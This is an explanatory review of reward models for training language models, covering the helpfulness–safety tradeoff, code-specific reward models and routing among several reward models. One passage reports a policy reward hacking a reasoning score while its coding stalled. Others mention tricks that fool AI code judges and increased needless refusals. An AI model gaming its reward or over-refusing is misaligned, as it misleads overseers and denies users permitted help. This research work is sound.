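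Ji and colleagues also checked the cost model's zero point against people's safety grades. It fell, as it should, between the lowest grade that people considered safe and the highest they considered unsafe. Without a meaningful zero, a limit on cost would be arbitrary. Anyone can download the dataset, but its licence forbids commercial use, so a company could not simply train its own safety model on it.

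### How strong is the conflict?

If helpfulness and safety conflict in a reward model, models that judge one well should tend to judge the other badly. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models, some of them ordinary reward models and others chat models asked to judge, on 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 kinds of harm. Each model compared pairs of answers and also took a harder best-of-N test, in which it had to rank a good answer above several worse ones.

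| Reward model | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-N | Harmlessness, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 81.4% | 63.9% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 76.4% | 70.5% | 51.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 54.3% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 79.5% | 60.4% | 67.4% |

For the top ten models, Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings, and conclude that one reward model can hardly excel at both. Looking only at the top ten weakens this evidence, because that selection can produce a negative correlation even where the goals don't conflict. A model can make the top ten by being very good at one goal and mediocre at the other, while a model that is mediocre at both is left out. Across all 19 models, the published scores on pairs give a rank correlation of about +0.69, so better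 judges of helpfulness were usually better judges of harmlessness too.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on helpfulness but came well behind GPT-4o on harmlessness. Part of that gap may come from chat models' safety rules, since some models gave neutral verdicts when asked to compare harmful answers. GPT-4o did well on both, but a version of GPT-4 had labelled the test data and may have had similar preferences. Human annotators agreed with those labels about three quarters of the time.

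The conflict between helpfulness and safety is easier to see in the policy. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models. Adding safety data made the models refuse more and lowered their average score on 11 tests of general ability, without making them consistently safer. Meta's helpfulness score had stayed flat in a similar experiment, but Meta used more than three times as much helpfulness data and measured the result with its own reward model. Both experiments found more needless refusals, so that problem is better established than a general loss of ability.

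The researchers also tried DPO. A model trained only on helpfulness data would answer dangerous requests, and one trained only on safety data struggled with questions such as how the greenhouse effect works. Simply combining the data did not fully fix either problem. Tan and colleagues got better results by choosing the safety data more carefully, so a second reward model would not have been the only possible remedy.

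They divided harmful prompts by what the model needs to answer safely. Some prompts contain dangerous content without any sign of bad intent, so the model has to know facts such as that acetomorphine is heroin, while the similar-sounding acetaminophen is a common painkiller. Other prompts reveal bad intent without naming anything dangerous. Models learned to handle bad intent from relatively little data and then stopped improving, but they kept improving with more examples of dangerous content. A Llama 3 model trained with a modified form of DPO on 14,000 safety examples, most of them about dangerous content, answered 90.2% of difficult real-world prompts safely. Ordinary DPO with 60,000 safety examples reached 77.5%. Both the data and the training method differed, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

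Safety may itself be too broad for one reward model. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the best reward models performed fairly consistently across helpfulness tasks, but their performance varied widely across kinds of harm. They did well on non-violent crime and specialized advice, but all were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual content, some were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance. A reward model with a good average safety score could therefore still judge poorly whether an answer reveals someone's private information.

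## Does a reward model trained for code work better than a general one?

Code differs from helpfulness and safety because a computer can check much of it. A developer can run a program against unit tests, which compare its output with the correct output, and reward the policy when the program passes. A code reward model therefore has to be compared with these tests as well as with a general reward model.

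### Why use a reward model when tests exist?

Good tests are scarce. DeepCoder, a collection with verified tests, has only 24,000 programming problems. Larger collections use language models to write the tests. In KodCode, for example, GPT-4o wrote both the tests and the solutions used to check them, so a misreading of the problem could affect both. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, trained a policy against the tests in each collection. The average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 25.0 to 37.0 with DeepCoder, but only to 33.5 with KodCode.

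Tests also need code that runs on its own. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) points out that most real code depends on other code, so a policy trained only against tests learns from an unusual kind of program. Running the tests takes time, and a program that passes them can still be slow, insecure or hard to read. Developers can measure speed directly, but the measurements are noisy outside a tightly controlled environment. Static analyzers, which inspect code without running it, find some security flaws but mostly look for known patterns.

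A pass-or-fail reward can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Several of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If eight programs written for a hard problem all fail, each gets a reward of 0, so none is better than the average and the policy learns nothing from that problem. The same happens when all eight pass. A reward model can still rank the eight programs, which helps if the ranking is right.

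### Preference pairs without annotators

Tests can also label preference pairs. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated tests automatically, sampled several programs for each problem, and compared the share of tests each one passed. The preferred program had to pass more than 80% of its tests and beat the rejected one by a minimum margin. They trained a reward model, AceCodeRM, on these pairs. Using it to pick the best of 32 sampled programs improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by about 10 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which was already better at code, by about 5.

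Zhu and colleagues used a stricter rule for their own reward model, CodeScaler. Each pair matched a preferred program that passed every test with a rejected program that failed at least one. Qwen3-8B-Base generated the programs during reinforcement learning on DeepCoder problems. The researchers ran 250 training steps, discarded the programs from the first 100, and kept 52,574 pairs. They also added pairs in which the rejected program answered a different problem, so that a policy could not earn a high score with good code for the wrong problem.

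To test the strict rule, they trained another version that accepted programs passing more than 70% of the tests. A policy trained with the strict version averaged 38.6, compared with 37.9 for the looser one. The difference is small, and the looser version did better on two sets of contest problems. Its average was lower because it did much worse on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

Commits provide preference pairs for code that is hard to run. A commit records a change to a codebase, so the version after the change can serve as the preferred answer and the version before it as the rejected one. The hard part is finding out what the change was meant to improve. Paul and colleagues searched GitHub for commits that changed a single file, and trained classifiers to find those aimed at goals such as security or memory use. They kept a commit only if several language models agreed that it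 had one clear purpose. Finally, a model wrote a prompt that the code could have answered.

The commits in their test set also had to come from changes that a project had merged and not later reverted. This gives the labels some human approval without the need to hire annotators. But a maintainer may merge a change for many reasons, and language models select which one the label reflects.

A third way to get preference pairs is to insert bugs into code. Paul and colleagues did this with answers from existing datasets, using the buggy versions as the rejected answers. The method is cheap and works for almost any code, but a reward model could learn to spot the kinds of bugs that language models tend to insert and miss others.

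Together these methods have produced far more data than human comparisons have. The team's code dataset has more than 350,000 pairs, over twenty times as many as HelpSteer3's code subset and Arena's website votes combined. The researchers say it is the largest open collection of code preferences.

### How Themis compares with general reward models

Paul and colleagues used the data to train Themis, a family of reward models built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They first trained the models on more than 110,000 general pairs to teach basic preferences such as relevance and helpfulness. They then used the 350,000 code pairs, which cover eight programming languages and five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security.

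The prompt can specify which criteria Themis scores. In training, 65% of the prompts named one criterion, 20% listed all five, and 15% named none. The same model can therefore score a program for security and then for readability.

The team also added two terms to the usual preference loss. One trains the model to keep predicting the text of the preferred answer, which helps preserve what it knew before. The other penalizes pairs whose scores have a sum far from zero. Scores of 102 and 101 would get a large penalty and scores of 0.5 and −0.5 would get none, though both pairs differ by 1.

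The researchers tested Themis and about 50 other reward models on some 8,900 pairs. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Type | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 8B | Code | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Themis, 0.6B | Code | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 79.3 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | Code | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
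| AceCodeRM, 7B | Code | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | General | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Athene, 70B | General | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 81.2 |

The Skywork model in this comparison is built on Qwen3, so it has the same size and family as the 8B Themis. Themis beat it by 4.5 points on correctness and by 11 to 20 points on the other criteria. The other two code reward models did no better than Skywork on average. Their training pairs came from test results, which contain no information about readability or security.

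Themis, by contrast, used separate labels for each quality and a test set that measured the same qualities. It therefore avoided the mismatch that Wang and colleagues suspected had caused the poor results of their HelpSteer3 code specialist.

The comparison also favours Themis because over 90% of the readability pairs in the test set, and more than three quarters of the security pairs, came from the same commit-mining process as its training data. Paul and colleagues used different repositories and later commits for the test, so Themis could not have memorized the answers. But it could still have learned what this process tends to select, which other reward models had no chance to do. Mined commits make up less than a fifth of the speed pairs, but most of the rest come from CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions that Themis also trained on.

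A test on contest problems is a fairer comparison. The researchers collected 40 programs for each problem, ran them, and measured how well each reward model placed the fully correct ones in its top ten. Averaged over three languages, the code-specific models Themis and CodeScaler both scored about 95, while AceCodeRM, also trained for code, scored 34. Among the general models, Skywork scored 91 and Athene, the best of them on pairs, scored 27. The best code-specific models were therefore modestly better than the best general model at identifying correct contest programs.

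### Should a code reward model be split further?

Paul and colleagues trained five reward models from the same 8B model, each on one criterion. If specialization always helped, these five should beat a single model that covers all five criteria.

| Training criterion | Specialist's accuracy on that criterion | Themis's accuracy on that criterion | Specialist's average on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
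| Correctness | 90.3 | 91.8 | 78.6 |
| Speed | 82.7 | 83.7 | 72.7 |
| Memory | 83.7 | 92.0 | 67.7 |
| Readability | 71.1 | 86.1 | 72.0 |
| Security | 87.3 | 93.3 | 73.4 |

Each specialist reward model did worse in its own specialty than the combined model. The combined model was trained on more data, which may fully explain the gap. But a developer who splits a dataset to train specialists faces the same disadvantage. The gap was largest for readability, where human judgement matters most.

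A model made by averaging the weights of the five specialists scored 77.1, compared with 87.9 for a model trained on all the data without criterion prompts. The researchers suspect that the specialists had learned very different score scales, which can happen when reward models are trained separately.

Another experiment kept the amount of data at 50,000 pairs and varied the programming languages. Starting from a Python-only training set, replacing most of the pairs with ones in seven other languages lowered the score on Python only slightly, from 86.0 to 85.2, and raised the score on C from 72.1 to 84.6.

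Even training on general preference pairs helped. Removing the two extra loss terms lowered the full model's average from 89.8 to 87.2, and also removing the general training stage lowered it to 85.1. Criterion prompts added about two points. These ablations support using one broad code reward model, trained on general preferences first, rather than several narrow ones.

### Does the policy write better programs?

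Paul and colleagues mainly tested how well Themis scores and ranks code, but Zhu and colleagues used CodeScaler to train policies. They built CodeScaler by further training the 8B Skywork V2 model on their code pairs. They trained two policies on DeepCoder's problems, each with a different reward, and scored each policy by its average share of correct programs on four coding benchmarks.

| Reward during training | 8B policy | 14B policy |
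|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork V2, 8B (general) | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B (code) | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Unit tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler, 8B (code) | 38.6 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler was the only reward model that produced better policies than the tests did. AceCodeRM also produced better policies than Skywork did, despite scoring nine points lower on the Themis benchmark. The two models differ in more than specialization, but this is another case in which accuracy did not reliably predict training results.

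The reward model CodeScaler outperformed the tests that labelled its training data. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to its graded scores, which give the policy more to learn from than a pass or a fail. This is plausible under GRPO, because tests give no signal on problems where every program fails. CodeScaler ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, and its errors apparently did not cancel this advantage.

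CodeScaler also outperformed the tests on two collections with AI-generated tests, KodCode and rStarCoder, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. It was trained using DeepCoder's better tests, which may have made it more reliable than the tests it replaced. The smallest gains could be due to chance differences between training runs, and the tests still did better on some individual benchmarks.

A reward model also allows training on problems that have no tests. The researchers generated 20,000 new problems and added them to DeepCoder's 24,000. They report that the 8B policy then scored 39.6, which is 14.6 points above the starting model. But training with CodeScaler on DeepCoder alone had already reached 38.6, so the new problems added only about a point.

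The general reward model, Skywork, failed more obviously on this larger set. Answers became extremely long, the reward dropped, and training collapsed. The best result before the collapse was 31.0. With AceCodeRM, training did not collapse, but performance declined steadily.

Speed is another advantage of using a reward model to choose among finished programs. With eight candidates per problem, CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds to choose, compared with 3.20 seconds for CURE, a method that writes and runs tests. The two were comparably accurate.

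### How much of the gain comes from specialization?

The main comparison between CodeScaler and Skywork overstates the benefit of code training because it also includes changes to how the policy received its rewards. Zhu and colleagues first checked that each answer contained a single block of code that a parser could read. They gave 0 to answers that failed this check and converted the reward model's score r for the rest:

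reward = ln(1 + e^r).

This formula always gives a positive number. A valid program with a score of −3 gets a reward of 0.05, and one with a score of 3 gets 3.05, so even a low-scoring valid program gets a higher reward than an invalid one. Such adjustments are called reward shaping, and they can help any reward model.

The comparisons so far differ in what they hold fixed.

| Comparison | The same in both | Different |
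|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B and Skywork V2 8B | Model family and size | Preference data, loss and criterion prompts |
| CodeScaler and Skywork V2, main results | Starting reward model, policy and problems | Further training on code pairs, and reward shaping |
| CodeScaler and Skywork V2, both with shaping | Starting reward model, policy, problems and shaping | Further training on code pairs |
| CodeScaler and AceCodeRM | Policy and problems | Reward model's history and preference data, among other things |

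The third comparison is the best evidence for specialization. Adding the shaping to Skywork raised the 8B policy's average from 29.3 to 32.0, and replacing Skywork with CodeScaler raised it to 38.6. Of the 9.2-point difference in the main results, shaping therefore accounts for about 2.7 points and training on code pairs for about 6.6.

However, those code pairs were also close to on-policy, because they contained programs that the 8B model had written for the same DeepCoder problems it was later trained on. Any reward model might improve after training on its policy's own answers, as Meta found with Llama 2. The results for the 14B policy suggest that this doesn't fully explain the gain, because the pairs came from a different model and CodeScaler still beat the tests by 4.2 points. But both policies belong to the Qwen3 family. Training Skywork on the same number of code pairs from unrelated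 models would better separate the effect of code data from that of on-policy data.

Data quality also mattered. The researchers trained a second version of CodeScaler on programs labelled using KodCode's AI-generated tests, then used each version to train a policy on rStarCoder's problems.

| Reward during training | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.3 | 29.4 | 13.2 |
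| CodeScaler, trained on KodCode pairs | 23.8 | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| CodeScaler, trained on DeepCoder pairs | 24.5 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

When trained on weaker labels, the code reward model did worse than the tests on two of the three benchmarks. A team without good tests would therefore have trouble training its own CodeScaler, although it could use the published one.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't easily explain the gain, since CodeScaler scored 87.4 and Skywork 87.3 on correctness in the Themis benchmark. The two models differed much more on another test by Paul and colleagues, which modifies pairs of correct and incorrect programs with tricks that fool AI judges. CodeScaler averaged about 73% on that test and Skywork 57%, not far above guessing. Training reinforces any answer that scores well, including wrong ones, so resistance to such tricks may matter more than accuracy on ordinary pairs. Nobody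 has tested this explanation directly.

CodeScaler also shows that a reward model trained for code can remain useful in other domains. It scored 79.9 on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, up from 75.0 for the Skywork model it started from, and 83.0 on chat, up from 80.6, while safety stayed about the same. This weakens the case for keeping a separate code reward model, since adding the code pairs to a general model's training data could also improve it on other tasks.

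Zhu and colleagues did not train a policy against a stronger general model, Skywork's Llama-based 8B version. It scored 92.8 on RM-Bench in tests by Liu and colleagues, above CodeScaler's 84.1. It might still be a worse choice for a Qwen policy, given what Malik and colleagues found about reward models whose lineage differs from the policy's.

### Using a reward model together with tests

A developer who has tests can keep them and use a reward model for something the tests miss. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one to judge the reasoning that a policy writes before its program. They had a larger model write reasoning for each problem, then a better version and a deliberately worse one, with a flaw such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model learned to prefer the better reasoning in each pair.

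During reinforcement learning, the policy received one point for using the right format and another if the program passed every test. The reasoning score, from 0 to 1, counted only if the program passed. Suppose two programs use the right format, and the one that passes has a reasoning score of 0.2 while the one that fails has 0.9. The passing program gets a reward of 2.2 and the failing one gets 1. If the reasoning score always counted, the failing program would get 1.9, almost as much as the passing one.

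The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, averaged 50.4 on a group of coding benchmarks before this training. Training with tests alone raised the average to 54.9, and the combined reward raised it to 58.5. When the researchers also counted the reasoning score for failing programs, the score approached its maximum within 50 steps while the policy's coding performance stagnated. This was reward hacking, and counting the score only for programs that passed the tests prevented it.

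Fan and colleagues also replaced their reward model with an older general one from Skywork. The policy did worse on LiveCodeBench over the first 500 steps, even though the two reward models were almost equally accurate on a test of 219 reasoning pairs (62.6% and 61.6%, a difference of about two pairs). But the general model was built on Llama, while the specialist was built on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was already trained for code and is closely related to the policy. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the preference data from that of the starting model.

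Their code reward model also helped train a mathematics policy, without being retrained. The policy averaged 51.5 on three tests, compared with 48.0 when only correct answers earned a reward.

### Can a simple check do the same job?

Some alternatives to tests are not learned models. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the tests with Pylint, a standard tool that scores Python code for errors and style without running it. The paper studied diffusion language models, which produce code by repeatedly refining a whole draft instead of writing it from start to finish.

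For one model, DiffuCoder, this raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 53.9 to 67.1. The gains on two other benchmarks were less than a point. A second model, Dream-Coder, scored between 0.1 points worse and 1.8 points better than with tests. Training was slightly faster because Pylint saved about 9% of the time needed to generate and score each answer.

The large HumanEval gain probably has little to do with judging code, since a reward for merely producing code in an extractable format raised DiffuCoder's score almost as high, to 65.2. Nearly all programs failed their tests on the difficult training problems, so the test reward provided little signal and was easy to outperform. For learned rewards too, outperforming a test reward means more when the tests provide a useful signal, as DeepCoder's did.

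### Longer software tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from short, self-contained problems, but a software agent may read several files, edit them and run commands before it submits a change. Tests are still a main source of reward for training such agents, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field. These tests usually run only at the end, so two failed attempts get the same reward even if one found the bug and the other never opened the right file.

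*SWE-RM* (2025) reports that a reward model which scores agents' attempts without running tests gave finer feedback and made reinforcement learning more efficient. It claims to be the first to use such feedback in training software agents. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) also uses learned rewards for long tasks, with rubrics that cover both the process and the result. These methods address a weakness of tests. But a reward model for agents has to judge much longer records than CodeScaler does, so success on contest problems is weak evidence that it can.

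### Verilog, a domain with little data

Verilog is a language for describing electronic circuits. There are almost no public human comparisons of Verilog code, and general language models write it poorly. Testing it requires a testbench, a program that simulates the circuit and checks its behaviour over time. These problems make Verilog a useful example for any specialized domain where good answers are rare and checks are hard to build.

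*VERIRL* (Teng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) started with a public collection of 700,000 Verilog designs. Removing duplicates, designs that would not compile, and low-quality or basic examples left 53,000 problems. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the descriptions as clear tasks and produced 5 to 10 testbenches for each.

A language model then wrote ten designs per problem, and each design's score was normally the share of testbenches it passed. To form a pair, the preferred design had to score above 0.8 and lead the rejected one by more than 0.4, and the rejected one had to score above zero. Many designs scored zero, so this yielded only 65,000 pairs.

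To get more pairs, the researchers showed the model the errors in its worst designs and asked for repairs. They then replaced each bad design's score with the average score of its repaired versions. For example, a design that passed nothing but led to repairs scoring 0.9 and 0.7 would get 0.8. This method raised the number of pairs to 240,000.

Rescoring teaches the reward model to favour some designs that do not work, which goes against the finding of Zhu and colleagues that strict labels work slightly better. Yet it helped a great deal in Verilog. On VerilogEval, a set of circuit-design tasks, the trained policy's first-try solve rate rose from 53.2% to 65.3%. The extra pairs may have helped more than the less accurate labels hurt. A developer with plentiful contest problems and verified tests can discard uncertain examples and still have enough left, but in Verilog that would remove most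 of the data.

The researchers also changed the reinforcement learning method to weight each example by its reward and by how likely the policy was to produce it. Together the two changes raised the result to 69.3%. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had solved 31.0% before training and 47.6% after DPO. The best earlier Verilog model in the comparison, which is twice as large, solved 68.0%.

A small team could follow this recipe, since training the reward model took about a day on eight A100 GPUs. But Teng and colleagues mainly compared their policy with other Verilog generators. To show that the specialized reward model was worth building, they would also need to train the same policy once with a general reward model and once with the testbench results directly as the reward. GPT-4o-mini wrote the testbenches, and any mistakes in them would carry over into the preference labels, so hardware engineers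 could check a few hundred of them.

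## How does a router choose between reward models, and does routing help?

A developer with several specialist reward models needs a router to decide which one scores each prompt or pair, and the router's mistakes can cancel out what the specialists gain. Suppose a code specialist is right on 90% of code pairs, a specialist for another domain is right on only 70% of them, and a general reward model is right on 85%. If the router sends a share p of the code pairs to the code specialist and the rest to the wrong specialist, the accuracy in percent is

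90p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 20p.

The router has to choose correctly 75% of the time (p = 0.75) to match the general model's 85% accuracy. If it chose correctly 90% of the time, accuracy would be 88%. At 60%, accuracy would be 82%, and the developer would be better off with the general model.

The break-even point depends heavily on how accurate the models are. If the code specialist were right on 87% of pairs instead of 90%, the router would have to choose correctly 88% of the time. If the code specialist stayed at 90% but the wrong specialist were right on 80% instead of 70%, choosing correctly half the time would be enough. Routing mistakes therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when all the models are fairly good at everything, but the possible gain from routing among such models is usually smaller.

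A router can try to predict which reward model will be right about a particular pair, rather than only recognize that the prompt is about code. If the two specialists made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right on 97% of the code pairs, so a perfect router could be more accurate than the code specialist even on code. For Llama 2, Meta used a fixed rule based on prompt tags and a score threshold. Later routers learn from data which model to choose.

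### Three designs for small reward models

In *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested three designs on five public datasets, treating each as a domain. The datasets were Anthropic's helpful and harmless pairs, SHP, OpenAssistant, HellaSwag (where the task is to choose the right ending to a passage) and Dahoas (pairs of AI-written answers). All the reward models were versions of DeBERTaV3, a small language model that processes text but does not generate it.

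- **MoRE** has its router inside a single reward model. Just before the output layer sit several small networks called experts. The router picks two of them for each input and combines their outputs in a weighted sum. The router and experts train together on all the data.
- **RODOS** has a separate reward model for each dataset. A sixth model, the router, reads the prompt and picks one of the five.
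- **ARLISS** works like RODOS but keeps only one full language model in memory. Each domain has an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and so does the router. The system loads the router's adapter to choose a domain, then swaps in that domain's adapter to score the answer.

| Design | Parameters | Average accuracy | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general model, large | 435 million | 69.7% | 0.08 s |
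| One general model, base size | 185 million | 69.5% | Not reported |
| MoRE, base size | 207 million | 69.6% | 0.04 s |
| RODOS, base size | 1,110 million | 70.0% | 0.08 s |
| ARLISS, base size | 197 million | 69.8% | 0.19 s |

The averages are almost the same, and Namgoong and colleagues treat scores less than two points apart as statistically similar. Two of the datasets could hardly have shown a difference, because every model scored about 50% on HellaSwag, no better than guessing, and above 99% on Dahoas. On the other three, RODOS was about one point more accurate than the general model of the same size.

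The paper gives no figure for how often the router chose the right domain. The choice was probably easy, since a Reddit question looks very different from an unfinished passage from HellaSwag. Real users' prompts are harder to sort. None of the five datasets was about code. The researchers also did not train a policy with any of the designs.

One argument for separate models is that a developer can add a domain without retraining everything. In this experiment, each pass through the data took 235 seconds for the OpenAssistant specialist and 2,426 for the router. Adding that domain would therefore take about half as long as retraining MoRE on all the data, which took 5,010 seconds per pass. Training all five specialists and the router took 7,355 seconds, longer than MoRE. The paper's claim of roughly 63% less training time compares the base-size designs with the large general model, so the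 saving mostly reflects the difference in model size.

### Ensembles run every model

A developer can avoid choosing between reward models by running all of them on every pair and combining the results. The simplest ensemble takes a majority vote. Suppose three specialists vote on code pairs, and the code specialist is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on 87% of pairs, which beats the general model in the earlier example without a router. But reward models often share training data and starting models, so their mistakes tend to overlap. If the two weaker specialists always made the same mistakes, they would decide every vote, and accuracy would fall to 70%.

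An ensemble can also average the models' scores, but then a model whose scores vary widely has more influence. If one model scores two answers 2 and 1 while another scores them −40 and −20, the average favours the second answer no matter how reliable the first model is.

A more cautious approach gives less weight to pairs on which the models disagree. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, tested a version of this idea, which they credit to Thomas Coste and colleagues. Each pair's weight is the share of models that agree with the majority, so with four models, a unanimous label has a weight of 1 and a label with three votes has a weight of 0.75. This method cannot correct the label when only the specialist is right, because the label still follows the majority.

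### LASeR picks one model per batch

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler has to divide the available plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In LASeR, each reward model is a machine, and each batch of 16 prompts is a play.

1. The policy converts the prompts into lists of numbers that represent their content, and the bandit averages these into one list for the batch, c.
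2. For each reward model, the bandit predicts a payoff from c and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It picks the model with the highest total.
3. The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt. The chosen reward model scores them, and the method forms ten preference pairs per prompt.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO.
5. The bandit uses the policy's training loss to update its estimate for the chosen reward model. A lower loss counts as a higher payoff.

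The rule in the second step, called LinUCB, gives reward model k the total

c · θ_k + α √(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c).

θ_k holds what the bandit has learned about the model's payoffs, and A_k records the kinds of batches on which it has tried the model. The bonus is large when the model has had few batches like the current one, and α sets how much this matters. Suppose the predicted payoffs of models A and B are 0.6 and 0.5, and their bonuses are 0.05 and 0.2. The bandit picks B, at 0.70 to 0.65. As it tries B more often, B's bonus shrinks, and the bandit returns to A unless B has done better than predicted.

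### LASeR's own results

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B using a pool of four 7-billion-parameter chat models as reward models. These models don't output a score directly, so the researchers used the probability each one assigned to an answer. The table shows the trained policy's accuracy on StrategyQA (commonsense reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics), and MMLU.

| Source of the preference labels | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
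|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the best RewardBench score | 84.3 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| Best single model in hindsight | 84.8 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 75.1 |
| Random model for each batch | 84.4 | 72.0 | 67.9 | 74.7 |
| Router trained on RewardBench | 83.1 | 72.7 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| Average of the four scores | 83.0 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| Pairs on which the models agree most | 84.0 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 75.4 |
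| LASeR | 86.0 | 74.8 | 68.2 | 76.3 |

The researchers repeated three of these methods with five random seeds. LASeR led the model with the best RewardBench score by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and the standard deviations were all below 0.3, so this lead is unlikely to be due to chance. LASeR also clearly led the agreement ensemble on StrategyQA and GSM8K, but its lead on MMLU was only about a quarter of a point, within the spread of the runs.

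On WildChat prompts, which include coding, mathematics and creative writing, an AI judge preferred the policy trained with LASeR to one trained with the reward model that scored best on RewardBench 56.3% of the time, and to one trained on averaged reward scores 72.7% of the time. Results were mixed on long documents, where the reward model only picked among finished answers. LASeR beat the best single reward model on question answering with Llama 3, but with Mistral 7B the two were within 0.4 points of each other on all four tasks.

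On average, the router trained on RewardBench did worse than picking models at random. It learned from only about 2,400 examples. For each one, its target was the reward model that ranked the answers correctly with the largest score gap. This target may favour models with widely spread scores. Labelled data alone is evidently not enough to make a router useful.

LASeR's gains on reasoning may not come from matching reward models to prompts either. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Exp3, a bandit that ignores the prompts and learns only which models have worked well so far. It averaged 76.4, slightly above the 76.3 from LASeR's usual setup. A bandit trained on WildChat and then frozen reached 76.2. GSM8K questions are much alike, so knowing the prompt may add little there. If so, the benefit comes from using several reward models while avoiding the weak ones, rather than from domain routing.

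The WildChat experiment is closer to domain routing. For mathematics prompts, the bandit used the Qwen reward model about half the time, while for creative writing it used OLMo and Eurus more often than Qwen. These choices are consistent with the models' scores on the corresponding parts of RewardBench, which the bandit was not given. The researchers had already sorted the prompts with a classifier so that each batch contained only one category, but the bandit still had to learn which model suited each category.

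### BayesianRouter picks one model per pair

Wu and Lu identify three weaknesses in LASeR. Prompts in the same batch may need different reward models, the bandit starts with no information about the models' strengths, and the bandit can settle on one model too early. In their tests, LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches.

Their method, BayesianRouter, has an offline stage and an online stage. The offline stage learns from existing preference data before the policy starts training:

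1. Each reward model judges 50,402 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, and the method records which pairs it gets right.
2. A small language model with 135 million parameters reads the prompt and both answers and produces a list of numbers, h, that represents the pair.
3. The router learns a similar list, E_n, for each reward model n. The product h · E_n is an estimate of how well that model can judge the pair.

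The router's training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as an ordinary reward model, but ranks reward models instead of answers. When one reward model is right about a pair and another is wrong, training raises the first model's estimated ability relative to the second's. A second loss term trains the router to predict separately whether each reward model will be right. This term lets the router learn from pairs on which all the models agree, which the first term leaves out.

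The online stage begins when the policy starts training. For each reward model, the router keeps a probability distribution over that model's list of numbers, initially centred on E_n. For each new pair, the router draws one list at random from each model's distribution, calculates the payoff each list implies, and picks the model with the highest payoff. The chosen model labels the pair, the policy trains on it with DPO, and the router uses the loss to update only that model's distribution.

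This method is called Thompson sampling. In the earlier example, LinUCB picked B because of its larger bonus and would keep picking it until the estimates changed. If the predicted payoffs are again 0.6 and 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2, Thompson sampling picks A about 69% of the time and B about 31%. The router therefore keeps sending pairs to both models and can correct a poor early estimate.

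### Did BayesianRouter produce better policies?

Wu and Lu trained a Llama 3 policy with a pool of four reward models. The first three tests in the table are chat tests, in which GPT-4 compared the trained policy with its starting version. The last two measure accuracy. The "best single model" row gives the best result from any one reward model on each test.

| Source of the preference labels | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
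|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| Random model for each pair | 58.4 | 52.5 | 61.2 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
| Majority vote | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| Ensemble weighted by agreement | 61.7 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 56.4 |
| LASeR | 60.5 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| BayesianRouter, online stage only | 61.0 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 56.6 |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 61.6 | 57.5 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 56.9 |
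| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

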